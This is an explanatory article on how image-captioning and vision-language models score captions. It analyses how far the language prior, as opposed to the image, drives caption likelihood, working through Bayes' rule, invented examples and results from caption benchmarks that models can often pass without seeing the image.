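# Language Priors in Image-Captioning Models: Does a Caption's Likelihood Reflect the Image or the Language Model?

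## How a captioning model assigns a probability to a description

Image captioning is the automatic writing of descriptions for images. Current captioning programs are a kind of vision-language model, a neural network that takes an image and text as input and produces text. The network writes by computing probabilities for words, so it can also compute the probability of an existing caption given an image. This probability is called the caption likelihood, written P(text | image). Researchers use it to rank captions, detect wrong ones and grade the output of image generators.

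A caption can have a high likelihood because it fits the image or because the sentence would be probable whatever the image showed. The second contribution is called the language prior, P(text), and much of the research on these scores is about which of the two dominates.

### Tokens and the chain rule

A tokenizer first cuts a sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each position, the language model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every entry in the vocabulary, and these probabilities add up to one. Training adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the token that came next in the training text. To write a caption, the model draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it and repeats.

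Scoring needs no drawing. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models*, write the likelihood of a caption **t** with m tokens, given an image **i**, as a product:

$$P(\mathbf{t} \mid \mathbf{i}) = \prod_{k=1}^{m} P(t_k \mid t_{<k}, \mathbf{i})$$

A captioning model calculates the probability of a description using the chain rule. It multiplies the probability of the first token given the image by the probability of the second token given the image and the first token, and so on to the end. This factorization is exact. Because the whole caption is already known, the network can compute all the factors in parallel, whereas it has to generate a new caption token by token.

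Multiplying many small probabilities is awkward, so in practice one adds their logarithms instead. A token's surprisal is its negative log-probability, which is zero for a token that was certain and grows as the token becomes less probable. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) gives the example of "The capital of France is now" followed by "Tokyo", and notes that "surprise" here is a term from information theory and implies nothing about what a model feels.

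*Is Information Density Uniform when Utterances are Grounded on Perception and Discourse?* (Gay et al., 2026) gives the surprisal of each word in the caption "A polar bear is swimming", both with and without the image. The values with the image come from PaliGemma, a vision-language model from Google, and those without it come from a text-only counterpart trained on the same captions. If a word has several tokens, their surprisals are added together.

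| Word | Surprisal without the image | Surprisal with the image |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10.34 | 10.45 |
| polar | 7.87 | 0.49 |
| bear | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| is | 0.98 | 1.43 |
| swimming | 2.95 | 0.39 |
| Sum | 22.22 | 12.77 |
| Mean per word | 4.44 | 2.55 |

If the logarithms are natural, the five probabilities with the image are roughly 0.00003, 0.61, 0.99, 0.24 and 0.68, and their product is about three in a million. That looks very low for a correct caption, mostly because of the first word. "A" accounts for 10.45 of the 12.77, about four fifths, although it does not describe the bear. The image mainly affected "polar" and "swimming". After "polar", "bear" was nearly certain with or without the image, and the image made "is" slightly less probable.

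Haley, Goldwater and Ponti (2024), in *A Grounded Typology of Word Classes*, measured how much an image lowers surprisal, word by word, in 30 languages. The drop was largest for nouns, followed by adjectives and then verbs. It was smaller for grammatical words, but still above zero for most classes of them. The drop also depends on how improbable the word was without the image. It is larger for "zebra" than for "woman", though both name visible things.

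### Length and averaging

No factor in the product can exceed one, so adding a token can never raise the caption's probability. *Time Series, Vision, and Language* (2026) notes that total surprisal scales with length by construction. In the example, the total surprisal given the image is 10.95 for "A polar bear" and 12.77 for the full sentence. The shorter, less informative caption therefore ranks higher by this measure, leaving aside the token that marks the end of a caption.

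The usual remedy is to divide the log-probability by the number of tokens. Lin and colleagues do this and then exponentiate the average, which gives about 0.08 for the five words above. Length still affects the score, however. "A polar bear" has a mean surprisal of 3.65 per word, against 2.55 for the full sentence, so the longer caption now scores higher because its additional words are easy to predict and dilute the high surprisal of the first. In general, padding a caption with stock phrases can raise its averaged score.

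Conventions differ on whether to take logarithms before averaging. *MASS* (Chung, Lim and colleagues, 2025) defines token likelihood as the mean of the probabilities themselves, which gives about 0.50 for the polar bear example instead of 0.08. With this formula, one very improbable word in a five-word caption can lower the score by at most a fifth of the maximum. With an average of logarithms, the same word can give the whole caption a very low score. The choice matters because many false captions differ from the true one by a single word.

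### Where the language model's expectations come from

Most vision-language models have three parts, as *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes. A vision encoder turns the image into a list of vectors, one for each patch. A connector, often called a projector, maps these vectors into the language model's token space. A pretrained language model then processes the mapped vectors followed by the text, with a mask that keeps each position from using later ones. In PaliGemma, according to Haley and colleagues, the connector is a single linear projection that yields 256 image tokens, and the language model is Gemma-2B. According to *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026), only the input stage differs from a text-only model; the later layers and the next-token objective are the same.

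The language model has therefore learned which words tend to follow which from a great deal of text before it receives its first image. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a connector of 50 million parameters joins a vision encoder of 400 million to GLM-5.2, a language model of 743 billion. Training changes only the connector, so the language model computes word probabilities with weights learned entirely from text.

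Most current models update the encoder and the language model together, but this does not remove the prior. The recipe in *GroundAnything* (2026) first trains only the connector on image-caption pairs, then trains all parts on a mixture of image-text data and pure text. In the second stage, the network is therefore still learning to predict words without an image. Captions also contain stock phrases. Haley and colleagues found that the image helps very little in predicting the word "photo", since so many captions begin with "A photo of". Chung and colleagues make the general point that a captioning model can give a token a high probability, whether or not it matches the image, if that token often followed the same words in training.

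The next-token objective doesn't distinguish between predicting a word well from the image and predicting it well from the preceding text. Although P(text | image) is conditioned on the image, changing the image may not change the probability much. *LookBack* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a gap between image-conditioning and image-sensitivity.

### Early captioners with a separate language model

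Ten years earlier, the two contributions came from separate modules. *From Captions to Visual Concepts and Back* (Fang, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes a system built at Microsoft Research that began with detectors for the 1,000 most common caption words. Each detector used regions of the image to estimate the probability that its word belonged in the description. A statistical language model, trained on more than 400,000 captions, then searched for likely sentences that used the detected words. The last stage re-ranked these candidates by a weighted sum of features, including the sentence's log-likelihood, its length, its log-probability per word and an image-text similarity from a separate pair of networks.

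With such a system, one could check how much each part contributed to a caption and change its weight. The authors considered the language model's prior useful because "running" follows "horse" more often than "talking" does, which helps to reject a false detection. The two parts were not fully separate, however. The language model took the detected words as input and could use the detectors' log-probabilities as a feature, so its likelihood already carried some visual information.

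*Language Models for Image Captioning* (Devlin, Cheng and colleagues, 2015) compared this pipeline with the design that soon replaced it, a recurrent network that takes the vision network's activations directly and produces the caption word by word. Both used the same vision network. They tied at 25.7 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human captions. The pipeline scored higher on the fifth of test images least like the training images (20.9 to 18.8) and lower on the fifth most like them (29.9 to 32.0). Human judges rated the pipeline's caption at least as good as a person's 34.0% of the time, against 29.0% for the recurrent network. The two differed more in repetition, as 60.3% of the recurrent network's captions had already appeared in the training data, against 30.0% of the pipeline's and 4.8% of those written by people.

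These numbers are consistent with joint training making stock sentences more likely, but they don't prove it. The systems also differed in how they searched for and re-ranked sentences, and Devlin and colleagues attributed part of the repetition to the dataset, whose images all came from 80 object categories. The recurrent network removed the separate language model, and its successors don't have one either, so researchers can't inspect the prior directly. They have to estimate its share, for instance by scoring the caption with a meaningless picture.

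### Likelihood, contrastive similarity and matching scores

Caption likelihood is one of three common ways to score an image and a text together. Chung and colleagues define all three. BLIP, the captioning model Lin and colleagues use in most of their experiments, was trained for all three at once.

Contrastive similarity is the score of CLIP, a widely used model that generates no text. One encoder turns the image into a vector and another does the same for the text, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the vectors:

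$$S(\mathbf{i}, \mathbf{t}) = \frac{f(\mathbf{i}) \cdot g(\mathbf{t})}{\lVert f(\mathbf{i}) \rVert \, \lVert g(\mathbf{t}) \rVert}$$

Training raises this value for true image-text pairs and lowers it for mismatched ones. A matching score instead comes from an encoder that processes the image and text jointly, followed by a classifier that gives the probability that they belong together, P(match | text, image).

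A matching score measures whether one caption fits one image, so any number of good captions can get 0.99 for the same image. A captioning model instead divides a total probability of one among all possible texts. An accurate caption in unusual words necessarily gets a tiny share, so a likelihood is informative only when compared with other likelihoods. The polar bear caption's probability of three in a million, for example, does not show that the caption is inaccurate.

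A caption's likelihood depends on word order, which contrastive models often ignore. Chung and colleagues illustrate this with a picture of a firewoman carrying a hose. The contrastive score is highest for "hose carries firewoman", which has the right words in the wrong order, while the token likelihood is highest for "fireman carries hose", which is well formed but uses the more common noun and gets the sex wrong.

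Lin and colleagues use the likelihood to retrieve the right caption for an image from several candidates, and report that it requires no more computation than BLIP's matching score. They also use it to judge whether a picture from an image generator agrees with the prompt, for which CLIP's similarity had been the standard measure. Cho and colleagues build on token likelihood to choose the best of several answers a model samples for the same image.

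### False captions and incongruous images

All these uses assume that the score drops when something is wrong, but "wrong" can mean two different things. One is that the caption is false, meaning it says something untrue about an image that may itself be ordinary. In an example from Lin and colleagues, people are posing in a kitchen, but the caption says they are cooking. Researchers often create such captions for test sets with a small edit. *FOIL it! Find One mismatch between Image and Language caption* (2017) replaced one word in a human-written caption and, of all the resulting candidates, kept the one that was hardest for an existing captioning model.

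An incongruous image contains something that clashes with the rest of the scene or with common knowledge, but its caption can still be accurate. *Breaking Common Sense* (Bitton-Guetta, Bitton and colleagues, 2023) includes a picture of Albert Einstein holding a smartphone, with a caption describing it. The picture is from WHOOPS!, a set of 500 synthetic images. The designers started with a plausible scene, in this case Einstein with a notebook, and replaced one element with something that could not have been there.

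In the kitchen example, the text conflicts with the image, so a score that depends on the image should be lower for "cooking" than it would be if the people were cooking. In the Einstein example, the caption matches the image, so the image should raise the caption's probability, which starts low because few texts mention Einstein and a smartphone together. If the score is still low, that doesn't show that the model detected the anachronism, since the same sentence would also be improbable beside a blank picture. P(text | image) is the probability of the words given the image, and it has no term for how likely the image itself is. A caption that leaves out the phone, such as "an old man with white hair", can therefore score well because it is true and common, even though the picture is just as odd.

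Chung and colleagues used pictures of fruit and vegetables with the colour removed to compare a true caption, "This tomato is gray", with a false one, "This tomato is red". The language prior favours the false caption and the image favours the true one, so the higher-scoring caption shows which contribution was stronger for that pair.

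## What probability theory predicts about the score

The tomato captions don't show how large either contribution is. Bayes' rule splits the score into two numbers that can be compared.

### Splitting the score in two

The probability that a text and an image occur together equals the probability of the image times that of the text given the image. It also equals the probability of the text times that of the image given the text:

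$$P(\text{image}) \, P(\text{text} \mid \text{image}) = P(\text{text}) \, P(\text{image} \mid \text{text})$$

Dividing both sides by P(image) and taking logarithms gives

$$\log P(\text{text} \mid \text{image}) = \log P(\text{text}) + \big[ \log P(\text{image} \mid \text{text}) - \log P(\text{image}) \big]$$

The left side is the caption likelihood. The first term on the right is the language prior, and the bracket is the image association, also called pointwise mutual information. It measures how much more probable the picture becomes given the caption. A captioning model can't compute the probability of a picture, but it doesn't need to. Moving the prior to the left shows that the association also equals log P(text | image) minus log P(text), which uses only probabilities of text.

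With the surprisals given earlier, the polar bear caption has a prior of −22.22, an association of +9.45 and a score of −12.77. The image makes the caption about 13,000 times as probable. "Polar" contributes 7.38 to the association, "swimming" contributes 2.56 and "is" contributes −0.45.

Chung and colleagues call the two parts the linguistic and the association log-likelihood. Yoon, Yoon and colleagues use the same split in *Decomposed On-Policy Distillation for Vision-Language Reasoning* (2026) to train a small vision-language model to imitate a larger one, and call the second part the visual information gain. They point out that log P(image) is the same for every text, so it can't affect which text ranks first. This is true of total scores, but if each score is divided by its caption's length, log P(image) is divided too and no longer cancels between captions of different lengths.

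The equation is exact only if P(text) is the average of P(text | image) over all images, weighted by how common each image is. Nobody can compute that average, so researchers use a substitute that is easier to compute. Shin (2026), in *BTS*, removes the image from the model's input and acknowledges that the resulting output is only a proxy for the true average. The choice of substitute affects the result. Chung and colleagues first consider averaging log-probabilities over random images, then settle on a black picture. Because an average of logarithms is never higher than the logarithm of the average, the first method would tend to underestimate the prior and overestimate the association.

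Averaging over images gives a partial check on any estimate of P(text). The ratio of P(text | image) to P(text), averaged over all images, must equal one, so no caption can have a positive association with every image. If an estimated prior implies that some caption does, the estimate is too low.

### When the prior reverses a ranking

Suppose an image has one true caption and one false one. The difference between their scores is the sum of two differences:

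$$\text{score}_{\text{true}} - \text{score}_{\text{false}} = (\text{prior}_{\text{true}} - \text{prior}_{\text{false}}) + (\text{association}_{\text{true}} - \text{association}_{\text{false}})$$

The second difference is positive if the image supports the true caption better, and the first is negative if the false caption is the more common sentence. When both hold, the false caption scores higher exactly when its advantage in prior probability exceeds the true caption's advantage in association with the image.

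Ko, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Bidirectional Likelihood Estimation with Multi-Modal Large Language Models for Text-Video Retrieval*, prove that a large enough prior advantage ranks a false text above the true one when matching texts to videos. They assume that the true text's advantage in log P(video | text) is positive but less than some number ε, and that the false text's advantage in log prior is greater than cε, where c is greater than one. The true text's score minus the false text's is then less than ε − cε, which is negative, so the false text ranks higher. Whenever the false text's prior advantage is larger than the true text's likelihood advantage, some ε between the two and some c just above one satisfy these assumptions, so the constants don't narrow the condition.

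The proposition doesn't show how often this happens, but in one of Ko and colleagues' tests, the text with the highest prior ranked first for 374 of 1,003 videos.

In this invented example of the arithmetic, a picture shows a sheep standing in a living room next to a sofa. The numbers are natural logarithms for whole captions.

| Caption | True? | Prior | Association | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
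| A dog in a living room | no | −12 | +3 | −9 |
| A sheep in a living room | yes | −18 | +8 | −10 |
| A living room with a sofa | yes | −11 | +5 | −6 |
| A kitchen with a stove | no | −11 | −6 | −17 |

The dog caption has a positive association because it describes the room correctly. Its prior is 6 higher than the sheep caption's and its association is 5 lower, so it scores 1 higher overall. This makes the false dog caption about 2.7 times as probable as the true sheep caption. The kitchen caption is also false, but it has the same prior as the sofa caption, so the gap of 11 between them comes entirely from association.

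Subtracting the prior from each score gives the association column. The order is now sheep (+8), sofa (+5), dog (+3), kitchen (−6), with both true captions above both false ones. The kitchen caption rises 11 points, from −17 to −6, but the sofa caption rises by the same amount and stays ahead.

A partial correction is often enough to change the ranking. Shin proves the exact condition for choosing the next token, when the correction adds a multiple of each token's association to its log-probability. A token overtakes the most probable one if the multiple times its lead in association exceeds its deficit in log-probability. If we apply the same condition to whole captions, any multiple above one fifth puts the sheep caption ahead of the dog caption, because the sheep caption leads by 5 in association and trails by 1 in log-probability.

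As a side effect, full subtraction favours rare sentences. A log-probability can't be above zero, so a caption's association can't exceed its surprisal without the image. This upper limit is 12 for the dog caption and 18 for the sheep caption. Lin and colleagues note that ranking by association alone tends to inflate the scores of rarer texts. In the example, the sheep caption overtakes the sofa caption, although both are true.

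### Why an odd picture need not lower the score

The sofa caption can still score −6 if a dog replaces the sheep in the picture, because the caption is true of both pictures and mentions neither animal. But sheep are much rarer in living rooms than dogs are, so one might expect that rarity to affect the score.

The rarity of an image doesn't affect the score, because it divides out. Suppose that pictures like the one with the dog are a hundred times as common as pictures like the one with the sheep, and that for both kinds about one caption in 400 is "A living room with a sofa", a log-probability of −6. This caption then occurs with the sheep picture a hundred times less often than with the dog picture. P(text | image) is the probability of the caption and image occurring together, divided by the probability of the image. Both are a hundred times smaller for the sheep picture, so the result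 is the same. Subtracting the prior adds 11 points to both scores, which leaves both at +5.

The sofa caption can get the same score for both pictures, but it doesn't have to. If people who describe the sheep picture almost always mention the sheep, less of the total probability remains for captions that leave it out. A model that had learned this would give the sofa caption a lower score for the sheep picture than for the dog picture.

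Captions normally leave things out, however. *A Survey of Current Datasets for Vision and Language Research* (2015) looked at photographs in which annotators had exhaustively labelled the objects, and found that a caption mentions 2.7 of 8.04 main objects on average. *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias* (2015) found that captions mention the most neglected kind of object about half as often as it appears. Those averages cover mostly ordinary objects, and a sheep on a carpet is presumably harder to ignore, so how much the score drops when a caption omits something odd has to be measured. Even a clear drop would only suggest that the caption left out something people usually mention, which could be something ordinary, such as a large dog in the foreground.

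To measure directly how odd an image is, a model would need to estimate P(image). Image classifiers also lack this estimate, because they learn only the probability of labels given an input. *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (2021) notes this limitation and therefore trains a second model on the inputs themselves to reject improbable ones.

Such estimates are not always reliable. *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification* (2020) cites cases of images unlike the training data receiving unnaturally high likelihoods, and uses a test that flags values that are too high or too low. In *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (2019), blends of two handwritten digits came out far less probable than real digits, but blends of two small colour photographs came out more probable than real photographs. A familiar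 animal in a familiar kind of room may be even harder to detect this way, since each part of the picture is ordinary.

The sheep example has a real precedent. The blog AI Weirdness (2018) reported that an image-labelling network found sheep easily in fields but labelled sheep indoors as cats and sheep in people's arms as dogs. The blog attributes this to the network associating the word "sheep" with treeless, grassy landscapes as much as with the animal.

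This would be a different failure from the one in the table, although both would produce the same wrong label. In the table, the picture strongly supports "sheep", but the prior outweighs it. If training has tied the word to grass, the association between the word and an indoor picture is itself low, and subtracting the prior can't raise it. The association reflects only what the model has learned about how words go with pictures, which can include expectations about scenes.

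### Three meanings of "relies more on the language model"

The claim that a caption's score reflects the language model could mean that the prior accounts for most of the spread in scores, that it reverses many rankings, or that the scores hardly change when someone swaps the image. These three interpretations give different answers in the sheep example.

Across the four captions, the variance of the prior is 8.5 and that of the association is 27.25, so the image seems to matter more. Without the kitchen caption, the variances are 9.6 and 4.2, and the prior seems to matter more. The result therefore depends on which captions the test includes, and a test with many absurd captions will make the model appear to rely more on the image. The two variances also do not add up to the variance of the scores, which is 16.25 for the four captions, because captions with a low prior tend to have a high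 association here. The two partly offset each other, so neither has a well-defined share of the total.

A true caption can be paired with a false one in four ways. Only the sheep and dog pair is ranked in the wrong order, so the reversal rate is 25%. The same model would have a reversal rate of 100% on a test made up entirely of close pairs like this one.

Suppose we replace the sheep picture with the picture of a dog in the same room, which gives the dog caption an association of +8 and the sheep caption +2. Their scores are then −4 and −16. This swap raises the dog caption's score by 5 points and lowers the sheep caption's by 6, which is a strong response to the image. Yet the dog caption scores higher with both pictures, by 1 point with the sheep picture and by 12 with the dog picture. A swap can't reveal the size of the prior, because a caption's prior is the same with both pictures and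 cancels out of the change in its score.

If two captions have equal priors and their associations with the image differ by 0.1 in the right direction, the model always ranks them correctly, even though swapping the image may barely change their scores.

Yoon and colleagues use a measure close to the swap. They compare the next token's probabilities with and without the image, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average association of the tokens the model might write at that point. Such a measure can separate two situations that Shin describes. In the first, which Shin calls blind trust, the image leaves the probabilities almost unchanged. In the second, the image lowers the probability of the leading token but not enough to displace it, so the prior may still have determined the outcome.

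A model can also follow one source because that source is more informative, without giving it more weight. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, tested this by giving four models a question, an image and a text passage that supported a different answer from the image. For "What color is the sky?", the passage described a grey sky and the photograph showed a blue one. The prior here is the model's preference between the two answers when it has only the question, so the passage counts as evidence and not as a language prior.

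Barua and colleagues measured each model's preference given the question alone (its prior), the question with the passage, and the question with the image. They predicted its preference given both the passage and the image by adding the prior to a weighted sum of the evidence from each. To vary the quality of the evidence, they blurred the image or replaced words in the passage. They fitted the weights on cases where at most one source was degraded and tested them on cases where both were. The sum explained 80 to 86% of the variance for three models and 69% for the fourth. Under Bayes' rule, the prior should have a weight of one. When they let this weight vary, it was close to one for three of the models and between 0.53 and 0.66 for Qwen3.5.

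On a set of real-world scenes, Qwen3.5 also weighted visual evidence about one and a half times as heavily as textual evidence, but it still leaned towards the passage's answer. The passages stated the answer outright and supplied almost three times as much evidence as the images. How often a model follows the text therefore doesn't show how heavily it weights the text. Similarly, the dog caption could score higher because the model exaggerates the prior or because it extracts too little information from the picture. The experiment used short answers and didn't vary the prior independently, so it is only indirect evidence about captions.

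### Whether using a prior is a mistake

Bayes' rule requires a prior, and the one a model learns in training is appropriate as long as captions are distributed the same way in use. If a blurred woolly animal is lying on a sofa, for example, "dog" is a better guess than "sheep". Lin and colleagues show that the unmodified likelihood is the best score when the two distributions match. If every caption is equally likely to be the right one, the best score divides the likelihood by the prior. A test built from pictures of sheep in living rooms changes how often "sheep" is right, so the training prior no longer applies.

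The defence also holds only if the model's probabilities are accurate. In the example, the prior favours the dog caption by about 400 to 1, and the picture favours the sheep caption by about 150 to 1. A ratio of 150 to 1 might be reasonable if the sheep is a dim shape in a corner, but a sheep in plain view should provide far stronger evidence, enough to outweigh any realistic prior. When the model ranks the wrong caption higher for a clear picture, the likely cause is an exaggerated prior or a weak association between picture and caption.

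Lin and colleagues suspect that BLIP exaggerates the prior even on its own training data. They reason that if captions follow the training distribution, subtracting the prior should not improve an accurate model's results. They drew 1,000 image-caption pairs from BLIP's training data and had the model find each image's caption among the 1,000. BLIP chose correctly for 37.1% of the images using the unmodified likelihood and for 71.7% after the prior was fully subtracted.

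The design of the test may also explain the improvement. Each of the 1,000 captions counts as correct for only one image, though a stock phrase may be a probable description of hundreds of them. If the other 999 captions come from unrelated images, the probability that a given caption is the right one is proportional to P(text | image) divided by P(text). Even with a perfect model, choosing the right caption would then require dividing by P(text), so the improvement is not in itself evidence that BLIP exaggerates the language prior.

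## Tests that score captions without the image

Researchers can check whether a caption test depends on the image by running it without the image. They give a model the true caption and the false ones with no image, or with a null image such as random noise, and count the most probable caption as its answer. The model can then tell the captions apart only by their wording. If it still does much better than chance, the true captions are also the more plausible sentences, and a high score with the image is weak evidence that the model used it.

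### The precedent in visual question answering

Visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about photographs, had this problem years earlier. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, found that in a widely used dataset "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions beginning "What sport is". Answering "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" was right 87% of the time. One cause was that people wrote the questions while looking at the photograph, so they asked about a clock tower only when there was one.

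To balance the dataset, Goyal and colleagues gave crowd workers 24 similar photographs for each question and asked them to pick one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. A model that doesn't receive the image gives the same answer for the original photograph and the new one, so it should get at least one wrong. A language-only model trained on the old dataset scored 48.2% on that dataset and 41.4% on the balanced one. The strongest model with images fell by almost as much, from 60.4% to 54.2%, so it had probably relied on the same patterns. Workers found no suitable photograph for 22% of the questions, for instance when it would have had to show a banana that isn't yellow, so the balancing worked least well where expectations are strongest.

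### Four caption tests, with and without the picture

Lin and colleagues found the same weakness in caption tests. They ran BLIP on four tests that pair each image with one true caption and between one and five false ones. BLIP scored the captions with the image and with random noise in its place, usually averaging the noise scores over three noise pictures. Three text-only language models (BART, Flan-T5 and OPT) also scored them. The table gives the percentage of images for which the true caption scored highest.

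| Test | Chance | Best text-only model | BLIP with noise | BLIP with the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARO, relations | 50.0 | 84.7 | 87.6 | 89.1 |
| ARO, attributes | 50.0 | 79.8 | 80.7 | 95.3 |
| ARO, COCO word order | 20.0 | 98.0 | 98.6 | 99.4 |
| ARO, Flickr word order | 20.0 | 98.6 | 99.1 | 99.5 |
| Crepe, changed words | 16.7 | 53.3 | 55.4 | 73.2 |
| Crepe, swaps | 16.7 | 72.7 | 69.7 | 78.1 |
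| Crepe, negation | 16.7 | 44.4 | 60.8 | 79.6 |
| VL-CheckList, objects | 50.0 | 60.3 | 68.2 | 92.6 |
| VL-CheckList, attributes | 50.0 | 55.0 | 58.7 | 78.7 |
| VL-CheckList, relations | 50.0 | 60.0 | 75.9 | 90.8 |
| SugarCrepe, replacements | 50.0 | 58.5 | 75.9 | 93.3 |
| SugarCrepe, swaps | 50.0 | 66.6 | 77.1 | 91.0 |
| SugarCrepe, additions | 50.0 | 61.2 | 70.9 | 91.0 |

BLIP scored 99.1% on ARO's Flickr captions when it was given noise instead of the image, so the image could add almost nothing. Even with the image, CLIP scored only 60.0%, and the best of the models that other groups had fine-tuned for such tests scored 95.7%.

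This part of ARO uses false captions made by shuffling the words of the true one. One shuffled version of "A white duck spreads its wings while in the water" is "white a duck spreads its wings in while the water". Any competent language model gives such a string a very low probability. The false relation captions swap two nouns, which often produces an absurd or ungrammatical sentence, such as "the trees is to the right of the bus".

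SugarCrepe's false captions are mostly ordinary sentences. One puts a clock tower behind a skyscraper instead of in front of it, and another replaces a duck with a swan. BLIP's accuracy on SugarCrepe was 71 to 77% with noise in place of the image and 91 to 93% with the image. Providing the image cut the error rate by about 60 to 70%, so the results clearly depended on it, although the same model and formula had looked nearly independent of the image on ARO.

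### Clues in plausible false captions

A blind accuracy of 77% is still far above the 50% expected by chance with two captions. *SugarCrepe* (2023) tried to prevent this by using ChatGPT to write fluent false captions, then filtering the pairs so that a model of common-sense plausibility and a model of grammar could no longer identify the true caption. Both models score about 50% on the final set, but BLIP with noise scores well above that.

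Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025), in *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, traced the remaining clues to the captions' origins. People wrote the true captions, which come from the COCO dataset, while a program wrote or edited the false ones. Udandarao and colleagues trained one small captioning model on images with captions and another on captions alone. Tested without images, the models averaged 79.0% and 78.8% on SugarCrepe, against 72.9% for CLIP with the image. Further training on COCO captions raised accuracy without images to about 82% by increasing familiarity with the style of the true captions.

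Caption length is another clue. In SugarCrepe's addition examples, the false caption is the true one plus a detail, such as a flower in a man's hand. Udandarao and colleagues scored the added-object captions with the language model LLaMA, without the images. When they used total log-probability, which favours shorter captions, LLaMA chose the true caption 92.0% of the time. When they used the average log-probability per token, which extra words can raise, its accuracy was 16.3%, well below chance.

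Filtering with text models removes only the clues those models detect. The grammar model used as a filter scores 52.7% on SugarCrepe, but Udandarao and colleagues got 67.8% and 68.5% from two models of the same family, and 79.5% from Flan-T5. Lin and colleagues got only 50% from Flan-T5, probably because they used a different scoring formula. A claim that a test is at chance without the image therefore applies only to the model and formula used.

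The problem also affects pairs that differ by one word. VALSE, another of the 17 benchmarks in the audit, includes the deliberately difficult pairs from *FOIL it!*. The text-only captioning model with further COCO training chose the true caption for 90.9% of these pairs, slightly more than the 88.8% CLIP achieved with the image.

### Training that favours plausible wording

If a model can pass a test by favoring plausible wording, training aimed at that test can raise its score without improving its use of images. Wu, Li and colleagues (2023) examined one such case, NegCLIP, in *The Role of Linguistic Priors in Measuring Compositional Generalization of Vision-Language Models*. NegCLIP is a version of CLIP trained further on photographs with their true captions and with false ones that have two words or phrases swapped. Wu and colleagues trained their own copy of NegCLIP and a comparison model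 that received the same photographs without the swapped captions.

They then picked out the hard pairs in ARO's attribute test, the roughly 15% for which three language models, on average, scored the false caption as more plausible.

| Model | All pairs (%) | Hard pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 61.4 | 57.9 |
| CLIP with ordinary further training | 63.2 | 60.4 |
| NegCLIP | 74.9 | 61.7 |
| BLIP's matching score | 88.6 | 88.1 |

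Training on the swapped captions added 11.7 points overall compared with ordinary further training, but only 1.2 on the hard pairs. By calculation, the gain on the remaining pairs was nearly 14 points. Wu and colleagues conclude that NegCLIP learned which sentences are plausible and nothing more about how text relates to images.

The first half of this conclusion is better supported than the second. NegCLIP's accuracy rose slightly on the hard pairs, where the false caption is the more plausible one. If NegCLIP had gained only a preference for plausible sentences, its accuracy there should have fallen. The same numbers would result if NegCLIP had become better at using the image but a stronger preference for plausible text had offset some of that gain. They would also result if it had learned a text preference that differs from that of the three language models.

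NegCLIP's score is a contrastive similarity, so a preference for plausible sentences isn't limited to caption likelihood. The preference isn't inevitable either, since BLIP's matching score had almost the same accuracy on the hard pairs as overall.

### Scoring captions in pairs

A test can also deny credit to blind scorers through its rules. Winoground, which Thrush, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Winoground*, built by hand, has 400 sets of two images and two captions. The captions contain the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants", and each fits one of the images. A model can earn three points per set:

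- The text score requires the right caption to beat the wrong one for both images.
- The image score requires the right image to beat the wrong one for both captions.
- The group score requires all four comparisons to be correct.

A blind scorer gives a caption the same score whichever image it accompanies. It therefore picks the same caption for both images and gets one of them wrong, so its text score is zero. Its image score is also zero, because the two images tie for each caption. Random scores do better, succeeding on the text score and the image score a quarter of the time each. The group score requires the two correct pairings to score highest of the four, which happens by chance a sixth of the time.

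Paired scoring denies credit for the language prior but doesn't remove its influence. Call the captions A and B, let d be the amount by which A's log prior exceeds B's, and let a and b be the leads in image association that each caption has over the other on its own image. The text score then requires

$$a > -d \quad \text{and} \quad b > d$$

In the invented example of the dog and the sheep, d is 6 in favor of the dog caption. On the dog picture, the dog caption also leads by 6 in association, so it scores higher. On the sheep picture, the sheep caption leads by only 5 in association, which is less than d, so the model loses the text point. It still earns the image point, because a caption's prior cancels when only the image changes.

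BLIP's caption likelihood shows this pattern on EqBen, a much larger test from *Equivariant Similarity for Vision-Language Foundation Models* (2023). EqBen uses similar video frames and computer-generated images with slightly different captions, such as a person touching a dish and a person holding it. Lin and colleagues report a text score of 9.6% and an image score of 26.1%. Random guessing would give a text score of 25%, so the much lower result suggests that BLIP often scored the same caption higher for both images. Subtracting the language prior raised the text score to 19.8%.

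A paired score can also be low because the model gives one image a higher score whatever the caption, or because it fails to detect the difference between the images. On EqBen's rendered scenes, BLIP had a group score of 44.4% when the images differed in an attribute but 1.2% when they differed in an object's location. On Winoground, most of the models that Thrush and colleagues tested scored zero on sets whose two photographs came from the same series.

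All those early models had group scores below the one sixth expected by chance, while crowd workers reached 85.5%. LLaVA-1.5, a later vision-language model, reached 24.8% when Lin and colleagues scored it by caption likelihood. Newer contrastive models have not improved much. *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* (2025) reports a score of 13.25% for the large version of SigLIP 2.

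*Test-Time Matching* (2025) reports a much higher score, 69.75%, for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The score rose to 91.38%, above the human estimate, when the evaluation used the matching of captions to images with the highest total score. Each matching contains both captions once, so their priors add the same amount to either total and cannot affect the choice. But each set has only two possible matchings, so guessing would be right half the time. The crowd workers did not have this advantage because they judged one image and one caption at a time.

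### False captions with a similar probability

The other remedy is to keep single images but choose false captions that are about as probable as the true ones. Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues (2026) built such a test in *Where Does Composition Break?*, using photographs with detailed annotations of objects, attributes and relations. A language model turned selected annotations into a fluent caption. They made each false caption by replacing one object, attribute or relation, and checked the replacement against the annotations to avoid captions that happened to be true.

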